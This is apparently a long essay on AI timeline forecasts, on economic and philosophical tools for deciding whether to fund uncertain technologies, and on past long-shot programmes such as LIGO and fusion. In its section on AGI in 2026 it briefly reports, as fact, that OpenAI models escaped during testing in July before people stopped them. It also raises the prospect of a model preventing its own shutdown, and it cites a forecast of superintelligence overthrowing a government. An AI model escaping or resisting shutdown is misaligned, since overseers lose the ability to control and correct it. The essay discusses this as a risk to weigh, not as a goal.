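Even professional forecasters can misdescribe their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the institute's finding that the average expert saw a 23% chance of one scenario for 2030. But the institute had asked panelists how the panel's members would judge the world in 2030, not how probable the scenario was. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its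 report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Too slow

Since 2024, experts have mostly underestimated AI progress, the opposite of Simon's error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). An OpenAI system solved such a problem in September 2026. Even the most optimistic quarter of experts on the LEAP panel gave only an 81% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%.

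Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, also graded his own forecasts. He had given the same event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts of task length have also looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be between 3 and 4 hours. Todd says a model reached 3 hours in April. Months earlier, someone replying to tdo's post about GPT-5 had doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's 25-minute horizon before the end of 2025. That seems to have been right, but by April the longest horizon was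 more than seven times GPT-5's. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher withdraws a forecast of a 24-hour horizon at 50% success by the end of 2026 because it already looked too low.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then revised this to 75%. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had also been slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to eighteen.

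Forecasters' errors since 2024 mostly concern test scores and revenue, so they aren't a reason to assume that everything will come early. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Even someone who had predicted every mathematics score perfectly might not know when AI would be able to run a hospital.

The most closely watched forecasters have not moved steadily in one direction either. The *AI 2027* group's single most likely year was 2027, and their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50%, were somewhat later. FutureSearch recorded that during 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for superhuman programming slipped to 2029 and Eli Lifland's to about 2032. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*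 (2026). The forecasters deserve credit for publishing these changes, which at least show how much a few months of evidence can move an informed opinion.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The next change was larger. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

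Lifland's group forecasts two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All members of the group now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

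Several methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave mid-to-late 2027, and extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on recent figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would speed up the work by a factor of only about 1.2. The forecasting model also deserves some suspicion because it has just missed by a wide margin, and its next error could be in either direction.

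The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for a different reason. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can quickly check whether an idea makes training more efficient. He adds that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mathematics is a good analogy for improving a score someone has already chosen, but critics answered that much of the work in AI research is choosing the score.

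*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, uses another definition in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

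| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
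| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, giving AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

Several of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down. A successful pause would make them irrelevant without making them wrong.

### Different words or different worlds

Erdil and Kokotajlo were asked about the same outcome before the same date, so the difference between their forecasts comes from their beliefs about the world rather than definitions. Erdil gave a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gave over 50%, which is at least a fourfold difference in odds. Erdil attributes his lower forecast to doubt that there will be a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so much, using a fixed stock of computers and data, that years of progress take months.

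The choice of event affects some forecasts much more than others. It makes little difference to Patel's, because he expects AI that matches experts in every field soon after AI that matches the best AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, forecasts for two outcomes that should have been almost the same differed by 69 years. Definitions also explain most of the disagreement about whether AGI is already here. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. Greg Brockman thinks AGI has arrived, but he could still agree with Patel about everything the model can and can't do.

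So wording explains much of the spread in the surveys and in the argument over Astra, while November's short-range forecasts differ mainly over the strength of the feedback. These two causes of disagreement interact. Suppose that after AI research is automated, AI would need another ten years at the old pace before it could do every job. If progress becomes 20 times as fast, the wait is six months, and it hardly matters which milestone a forecaster means. If it becomes only 1.7 times as fast, the wait is almost six years, so the forecaster needs to specify the milestone.

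Test scores won't easily resolve this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that Lifland and Erdil disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what the scores mean. In the survey it analyses, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as those who didn't. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, makes a related distinction between the direction of AI progress and its speed and scale. Rising scores are strong evidence about the direction, which Erdil accepts, but he still gives only a 50% chance of full automation by 2040.

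### What an honest forecast would include

METR's assessments are a good model for modest claims. In November, METR (2026) wrote of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research. That names an ability and a model, and admits doubt. A laboratory that already gives a definition and a probability for its own progress should add further dates, the conditions it is assuming and its previous figures. With invented numbers, it might say:

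> An automated researcher is a system that, working alone, would improve our models faster than our best researchers could without AI. We think there is a 15% chance that any company has one by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2029 and 75% by the end of 2035, if no law or agreement slows the work. We raised the 2029 estimate from 25% last year because AI now saves our researchers more time. An outside group will test whether that saving has grown by next June, and if it has not, we will lower the 2029 estimate.

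A forecaster is calibrated if about 40% of the events they give a 40% chance happen. Nobody can judge that from one forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated person would see about one in fourteen of their 7% forecasts come true, so Todd's 7% for a Millennium Prize problem does not by itself show poor calibration, although it looks terrible now. A laboratory should therefore also publish dozens of smaller forecasts, such as next quarter's test scores, so that outsiders can check its calibration.

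Waiting until 2029 will provide only modest evidence about whose forecast is better. Suppose Kokotajlo's "over 50%" means 60%, compared with Erdil's 20%. An explosion before 2029 would then be three times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's. If there is no explosion by then, that result is twice as likely on Erdil's view (80% against 40%), so someone who started out undecided should favour Erdil by two to one, which is not enough to refute Kokotajlo.

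Smaller predictions could be checked sooner. Erdil expects that by next year AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel suggests testing how fast a system masters a game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

The most informative experiment would test the feedback directly. A company could give a team of AI systems and a team of its best researchers, working without AI, the same computing budget and several months to make training more efficient. That would show whether SAR had arrived. To test whether an explosion was under way, the company would keep the computing budget fixed across generations of AI researchers and check whether each made faster progress than the last. Erdil should change his mind if the pace kept multiplying, and Kokotajlo should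 change his if it levelled off. Only the laboratories have the computers and records to do this. Even after three months inside one, METR could only narrow the overall speed-up to a factor of between 1.3 and 3.

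## When a distant, uncertain technology is worth pursuing

A funder can decide whether to pay for another year of work on a technology without knowing when it will arrive, or even whether anyone can build it. Oil companies drill test wells before they know whether there is oil, and drug companies test compounds that mostly fail. Economists and philosophers of science have developed several tools for such decisions, and some long shots look much better under these tools than common sense would suggest.

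### Paying for one stage at a time

The simplest tool is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, minus the cost. Most long shots look terrible if a funder applies this to the whole project at once. In an invented example, a first stage of research costs 10 and has a 10% chance of showing promise. If it does, a second stage costs 100 and has a 50% chance of producing a success worth 1,000. Otherwise, the project is bound to fail. The overall chance of success is 5%, so a funder who commits to both stages at the outset pays 110 for an expected return of 50, an expected loss of 60.

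A funder who can stop after the first stage should do a different sum:

−10 + 0.1 × (−100 + 0.5 × 1,000) = +30

The technology is the same, but the funder saves 100 in the nine cases out of ten where the first stage shows no promise, which is worth 90 on average. This is option value, the value of being able to continue or stop a project after learning more. It also greatly lowers the chance of success that a project needs. The first stage would need a 22% chance of showing promise to justify committing to both stages at the start, but anything above 2.5% is enough if the funder can stop after the first. At 2.5%, the whole project has about a one in eighty chance of succeeding.

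Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied multi-stage projects in which costs add up along the way, the benefit comes only at the end, and the sponsor can quit at any point. They found that greater uncertainty about the benefit should make the sponsor more willing to continue, because further research might reveal a very large benefit, and the sponsor can stop if it turns out to be very small.

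Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the current estimate of the final benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate, which measures how uncertain it is. If Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the sponsor should continue as long as

C < E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where the right-hand side is the average value of Y in the cases where Y is at least μ. The table applies this formula to an invented project that would cost another 100 to finish.

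| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

In the last row, the sponsor pays to continue a project that she expects to be worse than useless because the estimate might improve, and she won't finish the project unless it does. The formula assumes that she reviews the project continually and that her uncertainty shrinks in step with the remaining cost. Being able to stop would have no value if she learned nothing until the end.

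Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied this method to a real decision in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*. After the 1973 oil embargo, American officials debated a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. Weitzman and his colleagues thought officials should instead ask whether the fuel looked good enough to make "taking a further look worth while". In their main calculation, from 1980 data, a development programme with $10 billion in subsidies was worth continuing even if the fuel seemed likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. If the government had had to commit to the whole industry at once, any extra cost would have ruled it out.

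The question "Should we pursue AGI?" covers both paying a graduate student's salary and building a data centre that costs billions. A person can sensibly support one and oppose the other, but arguments about AGI often fail to separate them.

The funder must also be able to stop. A laboratory that has signed long contracts for electricity and promised its investors AGI has given up much of its option value, even if its research plan allows for stopping. People also don't reliably quit at the right time. In the experiment with simulated airlines, players who had fallen far behind an ambitious target took bigger risks.

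### Why the long shot may come first

Most funders have several projects to choose from. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and contains an uncertain prize, and she can keep only the best prize she finds. He proved that she should give every box a score, open the one with the highest score, and stop once she has a prize larger than every remaining score. If a box contains a prize V with probability p and otherwise nothing, and costs c to open, the score is

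V − c/p

Here are two invented projects:

| | Long shot | Safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 500 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 90% |
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Expected value | 40 | 80 |
| Weitzman's score | 400 | 89 |

Pandora should try the long shot first, although its expected value is only half that of the safe project. If the long shot succeeds, she doesn't need to pay for the safe project. Starting with the safe project never saves her anything, because even if it succeeds, 500 is so much better than 100 that she should still try the long shot.

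*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives much the same explanation for a result like the one in Weitzman's example. In that example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product. One process would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other costs more and takes longer to develop, and it has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The first is worth 55.5 by itself and the second only 19.7, but the company should develop the second one first.

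Starting with the risky option adds only a little value. In Weitzman's example, the best plan that starts with the risky process is worth 56.3, and the best plan that starts with the other is worth 55.9. With the invented projects, the figures are 112 and 111. Whether Pandora tries the long shot at all matters far more, since the safe project alone is worth only 80. But if she can afford to open only one box, she should choose the safe project. So a small charity that can fund one project and a government that can fund several could agree on every number and still rightly make different decisions about the same long shot.

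If several projects are different routes to the same prize, V is the same for all of them, and Pandora should start with the one that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose one approach to AGI has a 20% chance of working and costs 100 to test, while another has a 5% chance and costs 10. The second should go first, even though it is more likely to fail, because its low cost gives it two and a half times the chance of success per dollar.

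Weitzman assumes that Pandora opens one box at a time, that the contents of one reveal nothing about the others, that she uses only one prize, and that opening a box does no harm. AGI fits these assumptions only partly. People can use both AGI and a specialised protein program, and researchers who experiment on one kind of neural network usually learn something about other kinds. Weitzman thinks such lessons are probably a reason to open a box earlier. He also notes that a modest project may be worth pursuing first if it earns money while the search continues, which is roughly how AI laboratories use sales of their current models. He adds in a footnote that the model can include a chance of a catastrophic accident, the subject of Jones's and Bostrom's calculations.

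### Start now or wait for better tools

A project can sometimes finish sooner if it starts later. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, considered a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At ten times the speed of a modern space probe, the journey would take 12,000 years, according to the space blog Centauri Dreams, and a later, faster ship would overtake the travellers on the way. But if people keep waiting for faster ships, nobody will ever go. Kennedy called this an incentive trap and showed that, at some point, another year of waiting saves less than a year of travel. A ship that leaves then will arrive before any other. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his estimate that the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, when the journey would take 145 years.

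Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives a formula for the best delay. If a job would take τ years with today's tools, and the tools double in speed every h years, the delay is

t = (h / ln 2) · ln(τ · ln 2 / h)

Waiting helps only if the job would take more than h / ln 2 years if started now, where h is the doubling time in years. That is about 1.44 doubling times. Heller estimated that the top speed of vehicles had doubled every 15 years since the first steam locomotive. At that rate, travellers facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. If the journey would take less than about 22 years, they should leave at once.

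Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues made the same calculation for computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* in 1999, when the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. An astronomer should immediately start any computation that would take less than 26 months. If it would take 41 months, she can wait a year, buy a faster computer, and finish three months sooner.

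The astronomer's computer gets faster while she is at the beach because other people are working on it. Research often doesn't advance this way. One reader of Centauri Dreams noted that if everyone waited for next year's computer, the sales that pay for progress would collapse. In 1982, the same reader ran a year-long calculation that a cheap home computer could later do in two hours, but would have learned nothing then without writing and testing the program.

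An invented example shows how much the case for waiting depends on where improvements come from. Suppose a research programme would take 60 years with today's methods, and the methods double in speed every 10 years regardless of what the researchers do. They should wait 21 years, and would finish 35 years from now. Now suppose that most of the improvement comes from the programme itself, so that the methods would double in speed only every 40 years if the researchers waited. The formula then recommends waiting just over two years, which would let them finish about two weeks sooner. Even this overstates the benefit of waiting, because it leaves out how much the researchers would have improved their methods by starting.

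Researchers should therefore wait for the tools that other people will build anyway, and work on the ones that nobody else will build. In 1995, someone who wanted to build AGI could leave faster chips to the video game industry, but that industry wasn't going to work out how to train large neural networks. Kennedy thought it irrational to wait for a breakthrough, because a single discovery rarely changes the overall rate of growth. McCarthy had a different reason not to wait. He expected AGI to need new discoveries, and somebody has to make them.

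### Hamming's test

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Labs, proposed a blunter test in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He said a problem is important only if somebody has "a reasonable attack" on it, however great the consequences of solving it would be. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would be very valuable, but he and his colleagues didn't work on them because nobody knew how to begin.

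One objection is that people often find an attack only by working on a problem that seems to have none. Hamming's partial answer was that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind, and when a new idea offers a way into one of them, they drop everything else and pursue it. So a problem with no attack can deserve some thought even if it doesn't deserve a career or a large budget. In the two-stage example, looking for an attack is part of the cheap first stage.

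People can also disagree about what counts as "reasonable". For decades, most AI researchers wrongly thought neural networks were an unreasonable approach to general intelligence. It would be fairer to ask the person proposing the work for an experiment, its cost and a result that would make her give up. A supporter of neural networks in 1990 could have supplied all three, but no one can do so for antigravity.

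An attack on part of a problem also counts, provided that solving the whole problem requires that part. Chess programmers had an excellent attack on chess, but playing it well turned out not to require the understanding that McCarthy was looking for.

### Working on an idea without believing it

Philosophers of science discuss these decisions in terms of pursuit-worthiness, or whether an idea deserves work, as distinct from whether it is true or likely to succeed. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, observed that scientists can think of far more hypotheses than they can test, because testing is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". He therefore wanted an economics of research. Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* turns Peirce's idea into a set of formal decision models.

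In 1977, Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, explains the puzzle Laudan wanted to solve. A new theory has nearly always passed fewer tests than the one it challenges. If scientists worked only on the theory with the best evidence, no new theory could catch up. Laudan answered that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but can rationally pursue the one that is solving problems fastest.

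Suppose an old approach to AI has solved 100 problems and solves 2 more each year, while a new one has solved 10 and solves 5 more each year. On Laudan's view, an engineer who needs something reliable today should use the old approach, and a researcher has good reason to work on the new one.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that a theory may be making slow progress only because few people are working on it. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when most physicists were working on other things, and then revived. In one example, 20 people work on an old approach and 100 on a new one. The new approach solves more problems in total, but the old one solves twice as many per person. Fischer adds that Laudan's rule hardly helps anyone choose between new ideas, which have no record to compare. *What Should We Do in Science?* quotes the philosopher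 Thomas Nickles, who thinks scientists should choose their next project less by past success than by "what it promises for future innovation".

Duerr and Fischer suggest judging an idea's promise by the virtues it might develop, such as explaining a lot, connecting facts that seemed unrelated, or leading to further ideas, and weighing these against the effort required. Scientists can even have good reason to pursue an idea they know to be false, as physicists do when they study highly simplified models of magnets. Two competent people may weigh the virtues differently and both be rational. This makes the account more realistic than a formula, but less useful to a funder who has to choose between two such people.

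Someone who thinks AGI has only a 5% chance of ever working can devote a career to it without being irrational or dishonest. The number of people working on AGI is therefore evidence that they find it worth trying, but only weak evidence that they think it is near.

An idea can also be worth pursuing for one person and not for another. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose that pursuing something is rational for someone if it serves a particular set of goals, so anyone judging a project has to say whose goals they mean. Companies and societies often disagree for this reason. Weitzman and his colleagues argued that a firm might refuse to build the first synthetic fuel plant because it would bear the whole risk while its competitors learned from the results. This was their main reason for a government subsidy.

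The opposite can happen in a race. Suppose nine laboratories already make it 90% likely that somebody will build a machine worth 1,000, and a tenth laboratory would raise the chance to 91%. The tenth laboratory adds only 10 to the expected value to society. But if all ten are equally likely to win and the winner receives the machine's full value, the tenth can expect to receive 91. If joining the race costs 50, its owners can expect to gain 41 even though society can expect to lose 40.

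### By-products and better uses of the money

Long-shot projects often produce useful things along the way. Duerr and Fischer count by-products, such as a better measuring technique, as benefits of pursuing an idea, even if the idea fails. Some experiments are valuable whatever the result, and Duerr and Fischer call an argument of this kind a "no-lose theorem". For example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not it found the Higgs boson, a particle their theory predicted.

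Trying to build AGI isn't a no-lose project in this sense. If a laboratory fails, it may have used the wrong method, too little computing power or too little data, so its failure is only weak evidence that AGI is impossible. A narrower experiment can come much closer to being no-lose. If researchers train a series of ever-larger models to find out whether their reasoning keeps improving, they learn something important either way.

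By-products can make a bad investment look good. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 5% chance of returning 1,000, so its expected value is −50. If it also produces by-products worth 70, the total rises to +20. But if another programme could produce the same by-products directly for 30, it would have a net value of 40, and anyone who wants the by-products should fund that programme instead. Supporters of a long shot can count a by-product at its full value only if nobody could have got it more cheaply by pursuing it directly. This is sometimes the case, because people can't deliberately pursue a discovery they haven't imagined.

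The direct programme in this example is an opportunity cost, the best thing the funder gives up by choosing the project. Šešelja and colleagues show that comparing projects one by one can hide this cost. A research centre might judge an expensive theory more promising than all its rivals but one, which is about as promising and much cheaper. If the expensive theory would use up the whole budget, the centre may do better to fund the cheaper one and a third that is slightly less promising.

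Critics such as Hanna and Bender think that pursuing AGI diverts effort from problems people could solve today. They may be right about the researchers, electricity and public money it uses, but their claim is weaker for private investment. If investors gave up on AGI, some of their money might go to medicine, but much of it would probably go to other investments with high expected returns.

### A prize large enough to justify anything

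All these calculations seem easy to exploit. An applicant can claim that AGI would be worth 1,000,000 and ask for 10 to work on it. The expected return exceeds the funding if the chance of success is better than one in 100,000, and nobody can prove that it isn't. If a funder still hesitates, the applicant can claim that AGI would be worth even more, and inventors of perpetual motion machines could argue the same way.

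One good reply is that the prize doesn't favour any particular applicant, because everyone with a plan for AGI can claim the same 1,000,000. When the prizes are equal, Weitzman's rule ranks projects by their chance of success per dollar. The size of the prize may persuade a funder to look for a route to AGI, but it isn't evidence that this applicant has found one.

The probability also needs evidence independent of the prize, such as a small experiment that worked or a similar problem that somebody has solved. Without such evidence, one in 100,000 is no better an estimate than one in a billion, which would reduce the expected return on the 10 to 0.001. Anyone who counts tiny chances of enormous benefits also has to count tiny chances of enormous harm. If the same project has one chance in 100,000 of causing a loss of 2,000,000, its expected value falls from zero to −20.

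Funders still have reason to consider large prizes despite these replies. If good evidence gives the project a 1% chance, it is worth far more than 10, and refusing to fund it would be a serious mistake. But when there is no evidence about a project's chances, a large prize justifies only a cheap attempt to gather some evidence.

### Six conditions

Šešelja and colleagues mention three requirements for the search for intelligent life on other planets. Researchers need a method, some likelihood of success, and benefits that outweigh the dangers. With the economists' results and Hamming's test, these grow into a somewhat longer list. A distant, uncertain technology is worth pursuing if:

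1. The prize, multiplied by a chance of success that rests on evidence, is worth more than the expected cost, allowing for the possibility of stopping early.
2. Somebody has a reasonable attack on the next step, and the goal really requires that step.
3. The next step is cheap compared with the whole project, its result will help show whether to continue, and the people in charge would be able to stop.
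4. The necessary tools and ideas would not improve just as quickly if the researchers waited.
5. No other use of the same people and money would do more good, counting by-products on both sides.
6. The danger to people who haven't agreed to it is acceptably small.

A project that fails one of these conditions may still be worth doing later or in another form. If it fails the fourth, the researchers should wait, and if it fails the fifth, they should do something else first. But doing well on the other conditions can't make up for failing the sixth. If a project might kill its backers' neighbours, the fact that it would probably make the backers rich doesn't justify it.

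### AGI in 1960, 2010 and 2026

In 1960, nobody had a reasonable way to attack AGI as a whole, but researchers had found ways to work on parts of it, such as searching through possible moves in a game and proving simple theorems. The work needed only a few people and some computer time. It was already producing useful by-products, including McCarthy's programming language Lisp, and the machines were far too weak to threaten anyone. A modest programme therefore met all six conditions, though the first was the most doubtful because there was little evidence for any particular chance of success.

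A crash programme would have failed several of them. Suppose AGI required a calculation that would have taken a 1960 computer a billion years (an invented figure), and that computers doubled in speed every 18 months. Under the wait formula, the best time to start the calculation would have been 2003, and it would have finished in 2005. No amount of government money in 1960 could have made up for the slow computers, but researchers could have usefully worked on ideas in the meantime. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast was badly wrong, but the case for a small programme didn't depend on it. A sponsor who had believed him and paid for the whole project at once would have wasted most of the money.

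By 2010, when Shane Legg and his partners founded DeepMind, AGI research was more promising than before but still unpopular. Graphics chips had made large neural networks affordable, and researchers could use video games to test cheaply whether a program could learn many different tasks. If the programs had learned nothing, the investors could have closed the company after losing a tiny fraction of what AGI has since cost. Chips would have improved without DeepMind, but few other people were working on general learning methods. Pursuing AGI was a good bet for a small company, and would have been one even if DeepMind had failed.

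The third condition was already less secure than it looked. A project has option value only for those who can stop it, and DeepMind's investors could stop funding DeepMind but couldn't stop anyone else. A promising first stage attracts competitors, and each decides separately whether to continue. In 2010 no government had prepared any way to stop AGI research as a whole, and few people saw a reason to.

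In 2026, AGI is hardly a long shot any more, and some people think it has arrived. It has become an important problem in Hamming's sense, because the laboratories plainly have a reasonable attack on it. Years of rising benchmark scores support their estimates of success, and the by-products of their work now include a solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

The next step is no longer cheap, though. Laboratories commit themselves to chips and data centres years before they know what the resulting models will do, so they are less free to stop than Roberts and Weitzman's sponsor. AGI also takes far more resources away from other uses than it once did, because it now occupies a large share of the world's advanced chips and many of its best programmers. The expected benefits may well have grown even faster, as a supporter could argue, but competing laboratories can still spend more than society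 would choose, for the same reason that the tenth laboratory joined the race.

The sixth condition is the hardest to meet. Weitzman assumed that Pandora could open a box, dislike what she found and close it again. OpenAI was still testing its models when they escaped in July, though people stopped them that time. If a later model could prevent people from stopping it, the sponsor could no longer choose whether to continue, and the option value that justified the earlier stages would disappear. Funders can reasonably keep paying for stages that end while people can still shut the system down, so before each stage starts, they need to know how anyone would tell whether a shutdown is still possible.

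## What earlier long-shot research programmes show

Governments have paid for many long shots, and some are now old enough to judge against their original promises. Physicists looking for gravitational waves found them after more than half a century. Fusion researchers have worked for even longer and still have no power station. Japan's Fifth Generation project built its prototype computers, but hardly anyone wanted them. Europe's Human Brain Project never reached its best-known goal, a simulation of the whole human brain.

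### Gravitational waves

Einstein predicted in 1916 that some moving masses send out ripples in space, called gravitational waves, but he found it hard to imagine any strong enough to detect. Saulson (2019), in *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection*, describes how physicists came to look for them anyway. In the late 1950s, Joseph Weber began building detectors from metal cylinders that would ring when a wave passed. He seems never to have asked how sensitive they needed to be, but his first detectors cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars, so he could afford to try without knowing. Within about a decade he was reporting signals. Other groups built detectors to check his results, and between 1972 and 1974 they found no similar signals.

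By then, Rainer Weiss of MIT had worked out a much larger and more expensive instrument, an interferometer, in which laser light travels along two arms at right angles and reveals when one becomes slightly longer than the other. Weiss also analysed what would disturb the measurement, and specialists are still astonished by how much he foresaw. In 1978, Paul Clark identified pairs of neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, as a source it could detect. These pairs spiral into each other, and physicists could calculate how strong the resulting waves would be and roughly how often they would arrive. To catch about one a year, a detector would probably have to measure a change in arm length of one part in 10²². For an arm 4 kilometres long, that is about one four-thousandth of the width of a proton.

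The physicists now had a reasonable approach, but they couldn't reach that sensitivity in one step. In 1989 they asked the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to pay for an early detector, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), and said better ones would have to follow. It would detect neutron stars merging up to 30 megaparsecs (about 100 million light years) away. They wrote in the proposal that the early detector had "significant possibilities" of detecting waves, and that if it didn't, a later detector probably would.

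A rough calculation shows how candid this was. An earlier design study had estimated that a detector with a range of 150 megaparsecs would see about ten mergers a year. The number of mergers depends on the volume of space the detector can search, which grows with the cube of its range, so the early detector could expect

10 × (30/150)³ = 0.08 mergers a year

Five years of uninterrupted observation would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting even one event. The American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (2016) agrees that the first stage was more likely than not to detect nothing, and calls the NSF's decision a huge but "measured" risk.

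LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. A sponsor who knew only that might have stopped funding it, but the first stage was mainly a test of the instrument, which had reached its planned sensitivity in 2005. In the hearing printed as *Unlocking the Secrets of the Universe* (2017), an NSF official told Congress that one of the main questions had been whether anyone could build a sensitive enough detector. The answer was yes, so in 2008 the NSF and Congress approved $200 million for a better one. On September 14, 2015, the new detector picked up gravitational waves from two black holes merging. By November 2026, LIGO and its partners in Europe and Japan had made 390 detections, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA catalog reaches 390 gravitational wave detections, a new frontier for astronomy* (2026).

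The physicists were less accurate about cost. The 1983 design study estimated about $100 million, but construction cost almost $300 million, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1999). The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Unlocking the Secrets of the Universe* (2016) gives a total of about $1.1 billion, including upgrades, operation and research grants. Congress refused to pay in the first year it was asked, and many scientists feared for their own grants. The argument made to the public also differed from the one in the proposal. When the NSF's director announced the two sites in 1992, he talked mostly about jobs, according to Inside Science.

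LIGO's by-products include better lasers, mirrors and ways of keeping equipment still, which may help companies that make computer chips. These are useful, but it's hard to believe they would have justified spending $1.1 billion if the detectors had never found a gravitational wave.

### Controlled fusion

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms. Physicists knew from the start that it was possible, because it powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb, but they didn't know how to keep fuel at around 100 million degrees for long enough to run a power station. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958, John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that the laboratory's ZETA machine had achieved fusion. The laboratory withdrew the claim a few months later.

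Fusion researchers do have an excellent measure of progress, based on work by the British engineer John Lawson in the 1950s. They multiply the density of the fuel (n) by its temperature (T) and by the time for which it holds its heat (τ). For the easiest fuel, a reaction that keeps itself going needs roughly

nTτ > 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Between the late 1960s and the 1990s, fusion researchers raised the best result more than a thousandfold. Rivals could also check one another's figures. When Soviet physicists reported remarkably high temperatures in 1968, a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them.

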